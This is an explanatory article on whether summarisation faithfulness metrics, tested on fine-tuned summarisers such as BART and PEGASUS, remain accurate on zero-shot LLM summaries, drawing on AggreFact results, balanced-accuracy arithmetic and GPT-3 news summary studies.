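# Do faithfulness benchmarks built on fine-tuned summarisers transfer to zero-shot large language models?

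## How faithfulness metrics are tested and what transfer would mean

Automatic summarisers often add statements that the source document does not support. Checking for these by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic faithfulness metrics (also called detectors), which take a document and a summary and return a score or a yes/no label. To test a metric, researchers have people label hundreds or thousands of summaries as supported or unsupported, then measure how well the metric agrees with those labels.

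Most of those labelled summaries date from 2019 to 2022 and come from systems trained specially for summarisation. Large language models (LLMs), which can summarise from a plain instruction, have since taken over much of the work, and researchers still grade their summaries with the same metrics. How far the old test results hold for LLM summaries is less settled than the routine use of the metrics suggests.

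### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, if its source document supports every statement in it, whether or not those statements are true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary placed the election in 2016, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article. This is an extrinsic error, which adds something, true or false, that the source does not contain. Another system's summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", when in the article he is Goldsmith's likely rival. This is an intrinsic error, which misrepresents what is in the source. Work on LLM summaries has added circumstantial inference, a plausible conclusion that is hinted at in the source but never stated.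 For example, two people in a dialogue discuss their children's dinner, and the summary calls them a married couple.

Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as faults. Maynez and colleagues would accept them, but found that over 90% of the extrinsic errors in their sample were false as well as unsupported. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) relied on that finding in *SummaC* when they grouped intrinsic and extrinsic errors under one "inconsistent" label. But the finding describes the summarisers of 2020. A model with more world knowledge may add more true background, and the same label would then cover a milder fault.

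### How a benchmark is made

Each item in a benchmark has a source document, a system's summary of it and a human label. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles from XSum, a dataset of BBC news, and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from different systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators read every summary with its article, marked the words that the article did not support, and classified each marked span as intrinsic or extrinsic.

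Other teams labelled summaries differently, some with five-point scales and some with crowd workers, and one dataset had a single annotator per summary. Laban and colleagues converted six such datasets into a common yes/no format and called the result SummaC, which is also the name of their metric. They chose different rules for different datasets, so a summary from SummEval counts as consistent only if all its annotators gave it full marks, while one from FRANK needs a majority. All six datasets use articles from XSum or from CNN/DailyMail, another news collection.

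The summaries in these datasets come largely from fine-tuned summarisers. Developers make these by taking a general language model, such as BART or PEGASUS, and training it on many article-summary pairs from one dataset. XSum's training set has about 204,000 articles, each paired with the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for it. Those sentences often include true details missing from the article body, and training rewards the model for reproducing them, so it learns to add details that aren't in the article as well as to follow the house style.

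A zero-shot LLM gets an instruction and the article, without example summaries or training on the task's dataset. How it summarises depends on its general training and the prompt. For instance, in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) told their models to leave out any new information, assumptions or personal opinions, an instruction BART was not given.

### The four families of metric

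*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) scores a summary by generating and answering questions. It picks out the names and nouns in the summary, and a language model writes a question to which each is the answer. Another model answers the question from the source. The more words the two answers share, the higher the score, and the average over all questions is the summary's precision. To measure recall, QuestEval generates questions from the source, weights them by importance and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R).

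A summary with perfect precision and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.46, so a low score can result from omissions as well as errors. In Scialom and colleagues' own test on SummEval, precision alone correlated better with human consistency ratings (0.465) than the full score did (0.420).

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the questions generated from the summary. In its toy example, the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets" and the summary has the Knicks beating the Bucks. The program selects "the Bucks" from the summary, generates a question about whom the Knicks beat, and gets "the Rockets" from the source. A trained scorer then compares the two answers and returns 0.20. A question that the source cannot answer scores zero.

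An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. Such models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and can fail on whole documents. Laban and colleagues show a case where the model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article supported a summary whose last sentence had no basis in the article. They instead compare every source sentence with every summary sentence, keep the highest support score for each summary sentence, and average those scores. In this case the scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the average falls to 0.67 and the lowest score identifies the unsupported sentence. A variant called SummaC-Conv uses a small trained layer to combine all the scores for each summary sentence instead of keeping only the highest.

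Some faithfulness metrics are specially trained models. Zha and colleagues (2023) trained one such model, AlignScore, on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (word pieces), scores each summary sentence against each chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi also found it brittle. When the source contained "2,000 ft", a sentence with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98 and the same sentence with "2000 ft" scored 0.02.

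*MiniCheck* (2024) trained its model on synthetic examples. For the first batch, the paper split each claim into separate facts and used GPT-4 to write two sentences per fact that support the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Removing one of them leaves a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. For the second batch, the paper deleted sentences one at a time from human-written documents. The trained model scores each summary sentence against the document and accepts it if the score is above 0.5.

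An LLM can also be prompted to judge faithfulness. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave ChatGPT an article and a summary and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the article supports all the information in the summary. One version of the prompt asked it to reason step by step before answering, and another asked for a score from 1 to 10. Luo et al. counted replies such as "mostly consistent" as a no. ChatGPT matched or beat earlier metrics on most of the six SummaC datasets, but it tended to pass summaries that shared much of their wording with the article, even when the meaning differed.

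### Reading a metric's accuracy

Most metrics return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a summary counts as faithful. Laban and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each dataset, using held-out labelled summaries. Someone who has only new, unlabelled LLM summaries cannot set a threshold this way.

The usual measure of success is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful summaries passed + share of unfaithful summaries caught)

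Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. If 10 of 100 summaries are unfaithful, a metric might catch 6 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 faithful ones. It has then caught 60% of the unfaithful summaries and passed 90% of the faithful ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 75%. But only 6 of its 15 flags are correct, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 40%. If 40 of the 100 summaries were unfaithful, the same two rates would produce 24 correct flags and 6 wrong ones, raising precision to 80% while balanced accuracy stayed at 75%.

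| | 10 of 100 unfaithful | 40 of 100 unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries caught | 6 | 24 |
| Faithful summaries wrongly flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Precision of a flag | 40% | 80% |
| Share of all summaries flagged | 15% | 30% |

A flag from the same metric is twice as likely to be right in the second batch. The SummaC datasets differ far more than these two batches, with between 6.6% and 90.6% of their summaries consistent. At the rates above, a flag would be right about 99% of the time in the dataset with the fewest consistent summaries and 38% in the one with the most. If LLMs make fewer errors than earlier summarisers, a larger share of the flags on their summaries will be wrong, even if balanced accuracy transfers perfectly.

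In the last row, the true gap in error rate between the two systems is 30 points, but the metric shows a gap of 15. The metric could also rank the less faithful system first. If the more faithful system's style raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, the metric would flag 33 of its summaries, compared with 30 from the less faithful system.

Researchers also report AUC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. AUC doesn't require a threshold, and random scoring would again give 50%.

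### The argument against transfer

Transfer means that a metric's measured accuracy, rank or threshold holds when the summaries come from a different kind of system. The case for doubting it runs as follows:

1. The benchmarks that established the metrics hold summaries from fine-tuned systems.
2. Zero-shot LLMs write differently and make different errors.
3. A metric's accuracy depends on how a summary is written and on the kind of error in it.
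4. So results from the old benchmarks may mislead about LLM summaries.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, put the argument in nearly these terms.

Most of the metrics above were tested on benchmarks built on fine-tuned summarisers, as the question assumes. QuestEval was tested on SummEval and 239 summaries by a fine-tuned BART. QAFactEval and Luo and colleagues' ChatGPT judge were tested on the SummaC datasets. MiniCheck is the exception, since its developers tested it mainly on LLM output. The older data are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), an August report on a new language model, includes 400 items from CoGenSumm and 1,250 from XSumFaith, both SummaC datasets, among its tests.

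The claim that LLMs make different errors from fine-tuned summarisers sometimes gets less support than it needs. Ramprasad and Wallace support it by citing *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced AggreFact, a pool of nine older datasets sorted by the age of the summariser. Its newest group (FTSOTA) consists of BART, PEGASUS and T5. Because AggreFact contains no zero-shot LLM summaries, it can show that errors changed between earlier generations of summarisers, but not that they changed again with LLMs. More direct evidence comes from dialogue summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, in which annotators found circumstantial inference often enough to give it a separate category.

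A metric's performance is likely to depend on summary style and error type because of how the metrics work. Laban and colleagues warn that sentence-by-sentence comparison may miss the support for a summary sentence that fuses two source sentences, so a faithful but heavily reworded summary may be wrongly flagged. A judge that relies on shared wording may also pass an unfaithful summary that copies most of its words from the source. On the same new summaries, performance could therefore improve for one metric and worsen for the other.

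Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't settle the question. AlignScore's AUC was 82.9% on SummaC and 68.5% on a collection built around LLM responses. Much of that collection is not summaries, and its creators generated the errors automatically, so the drop has several causes. The part based on CNN/DailyMail articles allows a closer comparison, with an AUC of 73.1%, against 76.9%, 82.3% and 89.1% on three older datasets from the same news source. But ChatGPT was asked to write the unfaithful summaries in that part, and deliberate errors may be harder or easier to detect than those a model makes when asked to summarise well.

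The conclusion of the argument is only a "may". It gives no direction and no size, and a metric that really did nothing but check support would be indifferent to who wrote the summary. It also bundles together three claims that can come apart:

- **Accuracy fails to transfer.** A metric with 75% balanced accuracy on old summaries has, say, 65% on new ones. If every metric loses the same ten points, the best one is still the best.
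- **Ranking fails to transfer.** The metric that came top on old summaries is no longer top, even if the average over all metrics has not moved. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports something like this for short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews, where plain word overlap beat most trained metrics. The domain was new there, so the result cannot isolate the effect of the summariser.
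- **Thresholds fail to transfer.** If every score drops by 0.2 because LLMs reword more, the order of the summaries is intact and AUC stays the same, but the old cut-off now rejects many faithful ones.

The kind of transfer that matters depends on how the metric will be used. Choosing an off-the-shelf metric requires a stable ranking of metrics. Filtering summaries requires a stable threshold, and publishing an error rate requires knowing the metric's accuracy on that kind of text and having some idea of the base rate.

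In a clean test, fine-tuned systems and zero-shot LLMs would summarise the same source documents. The same annotators would label all the summaries under the same instructions, without knowing which system wrote each one. Each metric would then score both groups of summaries, using a threshold fixed in advance on older data. The comparison would also need to account for length, since a three-sentence summary has more chances to contain an error than a one-sentence summary.

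The test would also have to be large. If LLMs are unfaithful 5% of the time, 500 summaries yield 25 errors, and the margin of error on a metric's measured catch rate of 60% is about 19 points either way. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) comes close to the human-rating half of this design. It compares human ratings of faithfulness for zero-shot LLMs, LLMs given five examples, and the fine-tuned models PEGASUS and BRIO.

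### Rankings that rest on an untested step

Researchers already draw conclusions that depend on transfer. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, report AlignScores on XSum of 61.9 for a fine-tuned BART, 86.1 for a prompted LLaMA and 82.5 for a prompted DeepSeek model. The gap may well be real, given how XSum training affects BART. But reading it as a difference in faithfulness assumes that AlignScore works the same way on both kinds of writing, and Ye and colleagues call individual metrics unreliable. *PrefixNLI* (2025) grades summaries with a larger MiniCheck model and with GPT-4.1, and cites earlier studies as evidence that these graders agree with human judgement.

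In a fuller case, a July 2026 study by Bhatnagar and colleagues compared three small LLMs, Gemma3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, on 32 documents each from news, medicine and law. Each model summarised every document 100 times with the same prompt, producing about 28,800 summaries in all. Bhatnagar and colleagues used AlignScore to assess factuality and two other metrics to assess similarity in meaning. Gemma3 had the highest average AlignScore on 23 of the 32 news articles and on 26 of the 32 documents in each of the other two genres, and they call it the most reliable and trustworthy of the three.

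They also measured stability, which is one minus the largest gap between any two scores among a document's 100 summaries. A genre's stability is the lowest value among its documents. On news, the AlignScore stability was 0.003 for Gemma3, 0.002 for Llama and 0.010 for Qwen. Each model therefore had at least one article for which two of its summaries scored almost a full point apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

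Bhatnagar and colleagues take this as a sign that an LLM will occasionally produce a summary detached from the source. The jump could equally come from the metric, as it did with the comma in "2,000 ft". Human labels on even a few dozen of the extreme pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the study has none. It cites the original 2023 paper for AlignScore's validity, though Bhatnagar and colleagues list expert evaluation as a useful addition and write that AlignScore "needs to be investigated".

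The ranking is safer than the stability figures in one respect. All three summarisers are zero-shot LLMs, so a bias that lowers every LLM's score equally would not change their order. But a bias that varies between models with their style could change it, and without labels we cannot tell which kind AlignScore has.

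## AggreFact, a benchmark sorted by the age of the summariser

Several generations of summarisers came before LLMs, so researchers could check whether metrics that did well on one generation also did well on the next. Tang and colleagues did this with AggreFact, which they released in 2022 and published in revised form in 2023. They ran nine metrics on the summaries from each generation.

### Nine datasets, three generations

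Tang and colleagues started from SummaC and kept five of its six datasets, leaving out CoGenSumm, which was meant for ranking pairs of summaries. They also stopped counting omissions as errors in Polytope. Polytope's annotators had marked omissions as errors, so a summary could fail in SummaC for leaving something out.

The nine datasets use different labelling methods. For XSumFaith, Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark unsupported words. For FRANK, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three crowd workers judge every sentence of 2,250 summaries and assign each faulty sentence to one or more of seven error types. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three experts rate summaries from 1 to 5. The experts' agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see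 each other's scores. Polytope comes from *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020), whose annotators marked each wrong segment and graded its severity.

The newer datasets mostly cover later systems. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, labelled errors themselves, and two experts marked individual words for *CLIFF* (2021). Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled names and other entities, with a separate category for added information that is true. The remaining two are FactCC, which two of its developers labelled, and a crowd-sourced set that Tang and colleagues call Wang'20.

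AggreFact sorts the summaries into three groups:

- **OLD** consists mostly of systems that predate the Transformer, the network design behind all current language models. Some of them write new sentences and others copy whole sentences from the article.
- **EXFORMER** consists of early Transformer systems such as BERTSum and GPT-2.
- **FTSOTA**, short for fine-tuned state of the art, consists of BART, PEGASUS and T5.

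The test set divides as follows, with CNN/DM standing for CNN/DailyMail.

| Articles | Dataset | OLD | EXFORMER | FTSOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | FactCC | 503 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN/DM | Wang'20 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN/DM | SummEval | 548 | 50 | 200 |
| CNN/DM | Polytope | 450 | 150 | 34 |
| CNN/DM | FRANK | 523 | 175 | 175 |
| CNN/DM | Goyal and Durrett | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN/DM | CLIFF | 0 | 0 | 150 |
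| **CNN/DM** | **Total** | **2,166** | **375** | **559** |
| XSum | XSumFaith | 430 | 423 | 0 |
| XSum | Wang'20 | 0 | 0 | 119 |
| XSum | CLIFF | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| XSum | Goyal and Durrett | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| XSum | Cao and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 239 |
| **XSum** | **Total** | **430** | **423** | **558** |

For the main comparison, Tang and colleagues used held-out validation summaries to choose a separate threshold for each combination of metric, dataset and group. They averaged the balanced accuracies, giving larger datasets more weight. Because each group had its own threshold, a fall in balanced accuracy from OLD to FTSOTA can't come from applying a threshold chosen on old summaries to new ones.

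### Accuracy fell on one news source and held on the other

In the next table, SummaC-ZS is the version of SummaC that keeps only the highest support score for each summary sentence. DAE splits a summary into grammatical relations between words and checks whether the article supports each one. The four ChatGPT judges differ only in their prompts, which ask for a yes or no (ZS), reasoning followed by a yes or no (CoT), a score from 0 to 100 (DA), or a rating of one to five stars (Star).

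| Balanced accuracy, % | CNN/DM OLD | CNN/DM EXFORMER | CNN/DM FTSOTA | XSum OLD | XSum EXFORMER | XSum FTSOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| ChatGPT-ZS | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT-Star | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |
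| ChatGPT-DA | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| ChatGPT-CoT | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

On CNN/DM, all nine metrics did worse on FTSOTA summaries than on OLD ones, by 13 points on average. QAFactEval dropped 18.7 points and ChatGPT-DA dropped 23, ending below chance. QuestEval dropped only 1.5, but its score on OLD summaries was already the lowest of the nine. It rose to third on FTSOTA, while QAFactEval fell from first to fifth. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

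Tang and colleagues attribute the fall to the obvious errors of older systems, such as repetition, which are easier to detect. The mix of systems in the OLD group could also explain it. Three of its systems in SummEval copy sentences from the article, and experts gave them between 4.97 and 4.99 out of 5 for consistency. Another OLD system, which rewrites freely, got 3.27. A metric can score well on that mixture by detecting copied text. The newer systems T5, BART and PEGASUS all scored between 4.85 and 4.94, so there is no such gap between them.

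Noise in the thresholds may also have contributed. FRANK has 223 OLD summaries for choosing a threshold but only 75 from FTSOTA, and a threshold chosen on fewer summaries is less reliable. Noisy thresholds can't fully explain the drop, though, because ChatGPT-ZS also lost 8 points, and it answers yes or no without a threshold.

The datasets changed along with the systems, so it helps to compare scores within a single dataset, where the labelling method stays the same. On FRANK, QAFactEval fell from 77.3 to 54.7, SummaC-Conv from 72.8 to 60.1 and ChatGPT-ZS from 69.4 to 51.9. On SummEval, QAFactEval also fell, from 81.4 to 65.2, but SummaC-Conv rose slightly from 80.1 to 82.7, ChatGPT-ZS rose from 73.5 to 78.3, and QuestEval stayed at 64.9. QAFactEval's decline therefore looks real, but the evidence for a general decline is weaker.

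Pagnoni and colleagues had found hints of the same pattern a year earlier. They report that entailment metrics and one question-answering metric did significantly better on CNN/DM systems without pretraining than on pretrained ones such as BART. In a figure caption in the same paper, though, they describe entailment metrics as doing best on the pretrained systems.

Newer detectors seem to follow the pattern. *FENICE* (2024) tests a metric of the same name, which splits a summary into claims and checks each one, on the same groups. Two leaderboards that appear to copy its results, Wizwand's *Factuality Evaluation on AggreFact-CNN (OLD)* and *Factuality Evaluation on AggreFact-CNN (FTS)*, show FENICE falling from 82.1 on the old summaries to 68.2 on the newest, and AlignScore falling from 78.0 to 53.5, which is close to chance. But AlignScore gets 80.2 on the newest XSum summaries, according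 to Wizwand's *Factuality Evaluation on AggreFact-XSum FTS*. These figures are second-hand, but the leaderboards' entries for the older metrics match those of Tang and colleagues.

The metrics showed no comparable fall on XSum. Of the eight with results for both groups, six scored higher on FTSOTA than on OLD, most of them by a few points. This is weak evidence that age doesn't matter, because every OLD and EXFORMER summary comes from XSumFaith, while every FTSOTA summary comes from one of four other datasets with other annotators. A change in labelling could easily hide a change in difficulty. The metrics also started low, with none above 67.5 on the OLD summaries.

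The average threshold was higher on CNN/DM than on XSum for every metric and every group. Tang and colleagues explain that XSum summaries reword more, which lowers the scores of even the faithful ones. Transferring thresholds between two collections of news articles was therefore already a problem, even without LLM summaries.

### What a pooled score hides

OLD systems wrote 70% of the 3,100 CNN/DM test summaries and FTSOTA systems wrote 18%, so a single score for the whole set mostly measures performance on OLD systems. Weighting QAFactEval's three results by the number of summaries gives

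(2,166 × 80.3 + 375 × 69.1 + 559 × 61.6) / 3,100 ≈ 75.6

and the same sum for QuestEval gives 64.8. Anyone choosing by these averages would prefer QAFactEval by almost 11 points, yet QuestEval is 2 points ahead on FTSOTA. It wouldn't take many old summaries to hide this. In a mixture of OLD and FTSOTA summaries alone, QAFactEval leads once the OLD share passes about 12%.

These averages are an illustration, not Tang and colleagues' own statistic. Balanced accuracy on the pooled summaries would also depend on how many summaries in each group are faithful.

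QuestEval's lead on FTSOTA is itself uncertain. Tang and colleagues ran a second comparison on the FTSOTA summaries alone, with one threshold per metric, and gave 95% confidence intervals. For the trained metrics on CNN/DM the results were:

| Metric | Balanced accuracy, % | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 70.2 | 67.0 to 73.4 |
| QAFactEval | 67.8 | 63.7 to 71.9 |
| DAE | 65.4 | 61.0 to 69.8 |
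| SummaC-ZS | 64.0 | 60.2 to 67.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 61.0 | 57.1 to 64.9 |

The intervals for QuestEval and QAFactEval overlap widely, and Tang and colleagues found no significant difference between QuestEval and the other trained metrics. The figures do support the conclusion that the 15-point lead QAFactEval held over QuestEval on OLD summaries had disappeared.

SummaC-Conv ranks last here, although it ranked first on the same group when each dataset had its own threshold. It also beat QuestEval by 74.4 to 69.4 in Laban and colleagues' original test on SummaC, which did not separate summaries by age. The better of the two on FTSOTA summaries therefore depends on whether the user has labelled data for setting thresholds.

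The method of averaging also matters. ChatGPT-ZS has no threshold to change, yet it scored 66.2 in the first comparison and 56.3 in the second, most likely because the first averages a separate result for each dataset and the second treats all the summaries as one set. Small datasets can distort the first kind of average. On Polytope's 34 FTSOTA summaries, SummaC-ZS scored 97.1 and QuestEval 17.6. Those scores equal 33/34 and 6/34, and the other scores are also multiples of 1/34, which suggests that all 34 summaries have the same label. If so, the Polytope scores measure only how often each metric gives that label. Without Polytope, QuestEval would still rank above QAFactEval on FTSOTA, with an average of 66.7 against 63.5.

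Pagnoni and colleagues describe a related problem. Across all of FRANK, scores from FEQA, a question-answering metric, rose with human judgements of factuality, but within any one system's summaries the relation was almost flat. FEQA scores could be used to distinguish better systems from worse ones, but not a system's good summaries from its bad ones. When they controlled for system and dataset, FEQA's correlation with human judgement was 0.00. A metric like this could look useful on a pooled benchmark and still be useless for filtering a single LLM's output.

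### The mix of errors barely moved

Metrics may have struggled with newer systems because those systems made different kinds of error. To check, Tang and colleagues mapped the labels from XSumFaith, FRANK, CLIFF and Goyal and Durrett's dataset onto one taxonomy. It classifies errors as intrinsic or extrinsic, and then by whether they occur in a noun phrase or in the predicate (the verb and the words closely tied to it). A further category covers sentences that are wrong as a whole. One of their examples of an extrinsic noun-phrase error is a summary in which a magnitude-7.5 earthquake halts shale gas drilling in Lancashire. They checked 30 unfaithful summaries from each of three datasets by hand and found the mapping over 90% accurate.

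The share of errors that were extrinsic changed little from OLD to newer systems, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument against transfer. On CNN/DM the share was about half and fell only slightly. On XSum it stayed at about 70%.

A shift from extrinsic to intrinsic errors probably explains little of the fall in QAFactEval's balanced accuracy. Among CNN/DM summaries with a single type of error, QAFactEval detected about 73% of those with extrinsic errors and 55% of those with intrinsic ones. If every error changed from extrinsic to intrinsic, its detection rate would fall by roughly 18 points and its balanced accuracy by half that, 9 points. Its balanced accuracy actually fell by 18.7 points, though the mix of errors hardly changed.

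The same type of error can also be much harder to catch on one dataset than on another. QAFactEval caught 79% of the summaries with extrinsic noun-phrase errors on CNN/DM but 55% on XSum, while ChatGPT-ZS caught 63% on CNN/DM and 74% on XSum. Knowing that an error is extrinsic therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether a given metric will find it.

Finer error categories may matter more. In FRANK, pretrained systems made fewer errors about people, events and circumstances than earlier systems did, so errors in linking sentences, such as a pronoun with no clear referent, made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Tang and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for linking errors and counts FRANK's pronoun errors as intrinsic noun-phrase errors. A shift towards pronoun errors could therefore leave the intrinsic share much the same.

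Pagnoni and colleagues found that the two question-answering metrics they tested detected these linking errors poorly and that DAE detected them best. This fits the results on AggreFact's FRANK summaries, where DAE fell only from 70.4 to 69.9 while QAFactEval lost 23 points. But DAE fell from 66.1 to 45.2 on SummEval, so linking errors can't be the general explanation.

The share of extrinsic errors on XSum probably stayed at about 70% because all the systems, whatever their age, learned to imitate the summaries that journalists had written for the dataset. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of those summaries, most of it extrinsic. A zero-shot LLM did not learn to imitate them, so there is little reason to expect the same share of extrinsic errors from it.

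Extrinsic errors may also have become milder. Cao and colleagues, whose summaries all fall in the FTSOTA group, found that much of the unsupported content was true, whereas most of it was false in Maynez and colleagues' older sample.

### One hundred conflicting labels

All these comparisons assume that different teams would label the same summary the same way. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries labelled faithful in one dataset and unfaithful in another. Ninety-eight of the conflicts were between FRANK and XSumFaith, and two were between FRANK and SummEval. Tang and colleagues settled all 100 by their own judgement.

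A hundred conflicts are few among the thousands of summaries in AggreFact, but they are concentrated where they affect scores most. FRANK's annotators found errors in 92% of its 1,000 XSum summaries, leaving only about 80 faithful ones. Balanced accuracy gives those faithful summaries half the weight, so changing a few dozen labels could move a metric's score considerably.

Agreement on the type of error was worse. FRANK and XSumFaith cover the same XSum summaries, yet their error distributions differ greatly even after mapping to the same error types. BART's XSum summaries have more intrinsic errors in Goyal and Durrett's dataset and more extrinsic noun-phrase errors in CLIFF. If labels vary this much for the same system, a moderate change in the mix of errors between generations could go unnoticed, which weakens the finding that the mix barely changed.

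### No LLM summaries

ChatGPT appears in AggreFact only as a judge. Tang and colleagues left summaries written by LLMs to future work.

GPT-2 is the closest thing in AggreFact to a prompted LLM. SummEval includes 100 summaries that GPT-2 wrote zero-shot, and judging by the counts, these are probably the SummEval summaries in AggreFact's EXFORMER group. On the 50 in the test set, ChatGPT-DA scored 82.0, QAFactEval 74.0 and SummaC-Conv 58.0. Fifty summaries are too few to settle a ranking, and GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for a modern model. Experts gave its summaries an average consistency rating of 3.40, the second lowest of the systems they rated.

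Any conclusion about LLMs is therefore an inference from earlier generations of summarisers. AggreFact's results don't reliably indicate whether metrics will be more or less accurate on LLM summaries, or which metric will be most accurate. Metrics did worse on newer summarisers on CNN/DM, but this trend didn't appear on XSum, and LLMs differ from BART in more than age. The CNN/DM trend is therefore weak grounds for predicting that metrics will do even worse on LLM summaries.

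Tang and colleagues themselves recommended labelling LLM summaries, which AggreFact lacks, and building "living" benchmarks that researchers would update as stronger summarisers appeared. They cited evidence that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned systems and that existing metrics could not reliably find errors in GPT-3's summaries.

Developers still test new detectors on the FTSOTA summaries. *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)* (2024) combines several LLM prompts and reports about 72% balanced accuracy on the XSum part, and *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) uses the FTSOTA set alongside collections of longer documents. *MiniCheck* includes AggreFact's fine-tuned summaries in a larger benchmark made up mostly of LLM output, so part of a detector's score still depends on how well it handles summaries from BART and other models of that period.

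## GPT-3 news summaries and the metrics that marked them down

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) was the first systematic attempt to run these metrics on a prompted LLM. The zero-shot LLM was text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The main fine-tuned summariser was BRIO, with one version trained on CNN/DM and another on XSum. The study also included T0, which is prompted like GPT-3 but had both datasets in its training data.

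GPT-3 received each article with a one-line request for a summary, three sentences long for CNN articles and one sentence long for BBC articles. It kept to the requested length 98% of the time.

### Readers preferred GPT-3

GPT-3's training data is not public and might have included the old test articles. Goyal and colleagues therefore gathered 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, from March to June 2022. Three crowd workers read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The table shows the share of articles on which the majority picked each system.

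| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, best | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN, worst | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| BBC, best | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC, worst | 56% | 29% | 15% |

The preference was clear on average but rarely unanimous. All three workers chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of the articles.

People can prefer a summary for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Goyal and colleagues deliberately left "best" undefined and asked workers to choose what they would like to see when browsing the web, though the instructions also told them to check facts and mark down incorrect summaries. In their written reasons, workers mostly rejected BRIO on BBC articles for misleading or incorrect information. On CNN articles, they rejected T0 because its summaries were short, included irrelevant details and missed key points. The workers' preferences are therefore some evidence about faithfulness on BBC articles,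 but very little on CNN articles.

### Metric scores pointed the other way on CNN

For the metric study, Goyal and colleagues returned to the standard test sets and sampled 500 articles each from CNN, DailyMail, XSum and a fourth news dataset, Newsroom. They added PEGASUS as a second fine-tuned summariser. Their five faithfulness metrics included FactCC, a classifier trained on artificially corrupted sentences. The metrics use different scales (QAFactEval's runs from 0 to 5), so the averages below are comparable only along a row and within one dataset.

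| Average score | CNN PEGASUS | CNN BRIO | CNN T0 | CNN GPT-3 | XSum PEGASUS | XSum BRIO | XSum T0 | XSum GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | .822 | .758 | .756 | .667 | .360 | .304 | .339 | .637 |
| QAFactEval | 4.41 | 3.83 | 3.75 | 3.64 | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.03 | 2.95 |
| SummaC-Conv | .114 | −.053 | −.061 | −.073 | −.299 | −.329 | −.304 | −.263 |
| FactCC | .374 | .182 | .201 | .243 | .247 | .203 | .222 | .398 |
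| QuestEval | .737 | .733 | .780 | .725 | .823 | .831 | .796 | .806 |

GPT-3 came last on CNN but first on XSum according to DAE, QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv. It also came last on DailyMail and Newsroom according to DAE and QAFactEval. FactCC fits this pattern less well, since it scored GPT-3 above BRIO and T0 on CNN. QuestEval scores hardly differed between systems on CNN or XSum, and QuestEval was the only one of the five metrics that did not rank GPT-3 first on XSum.

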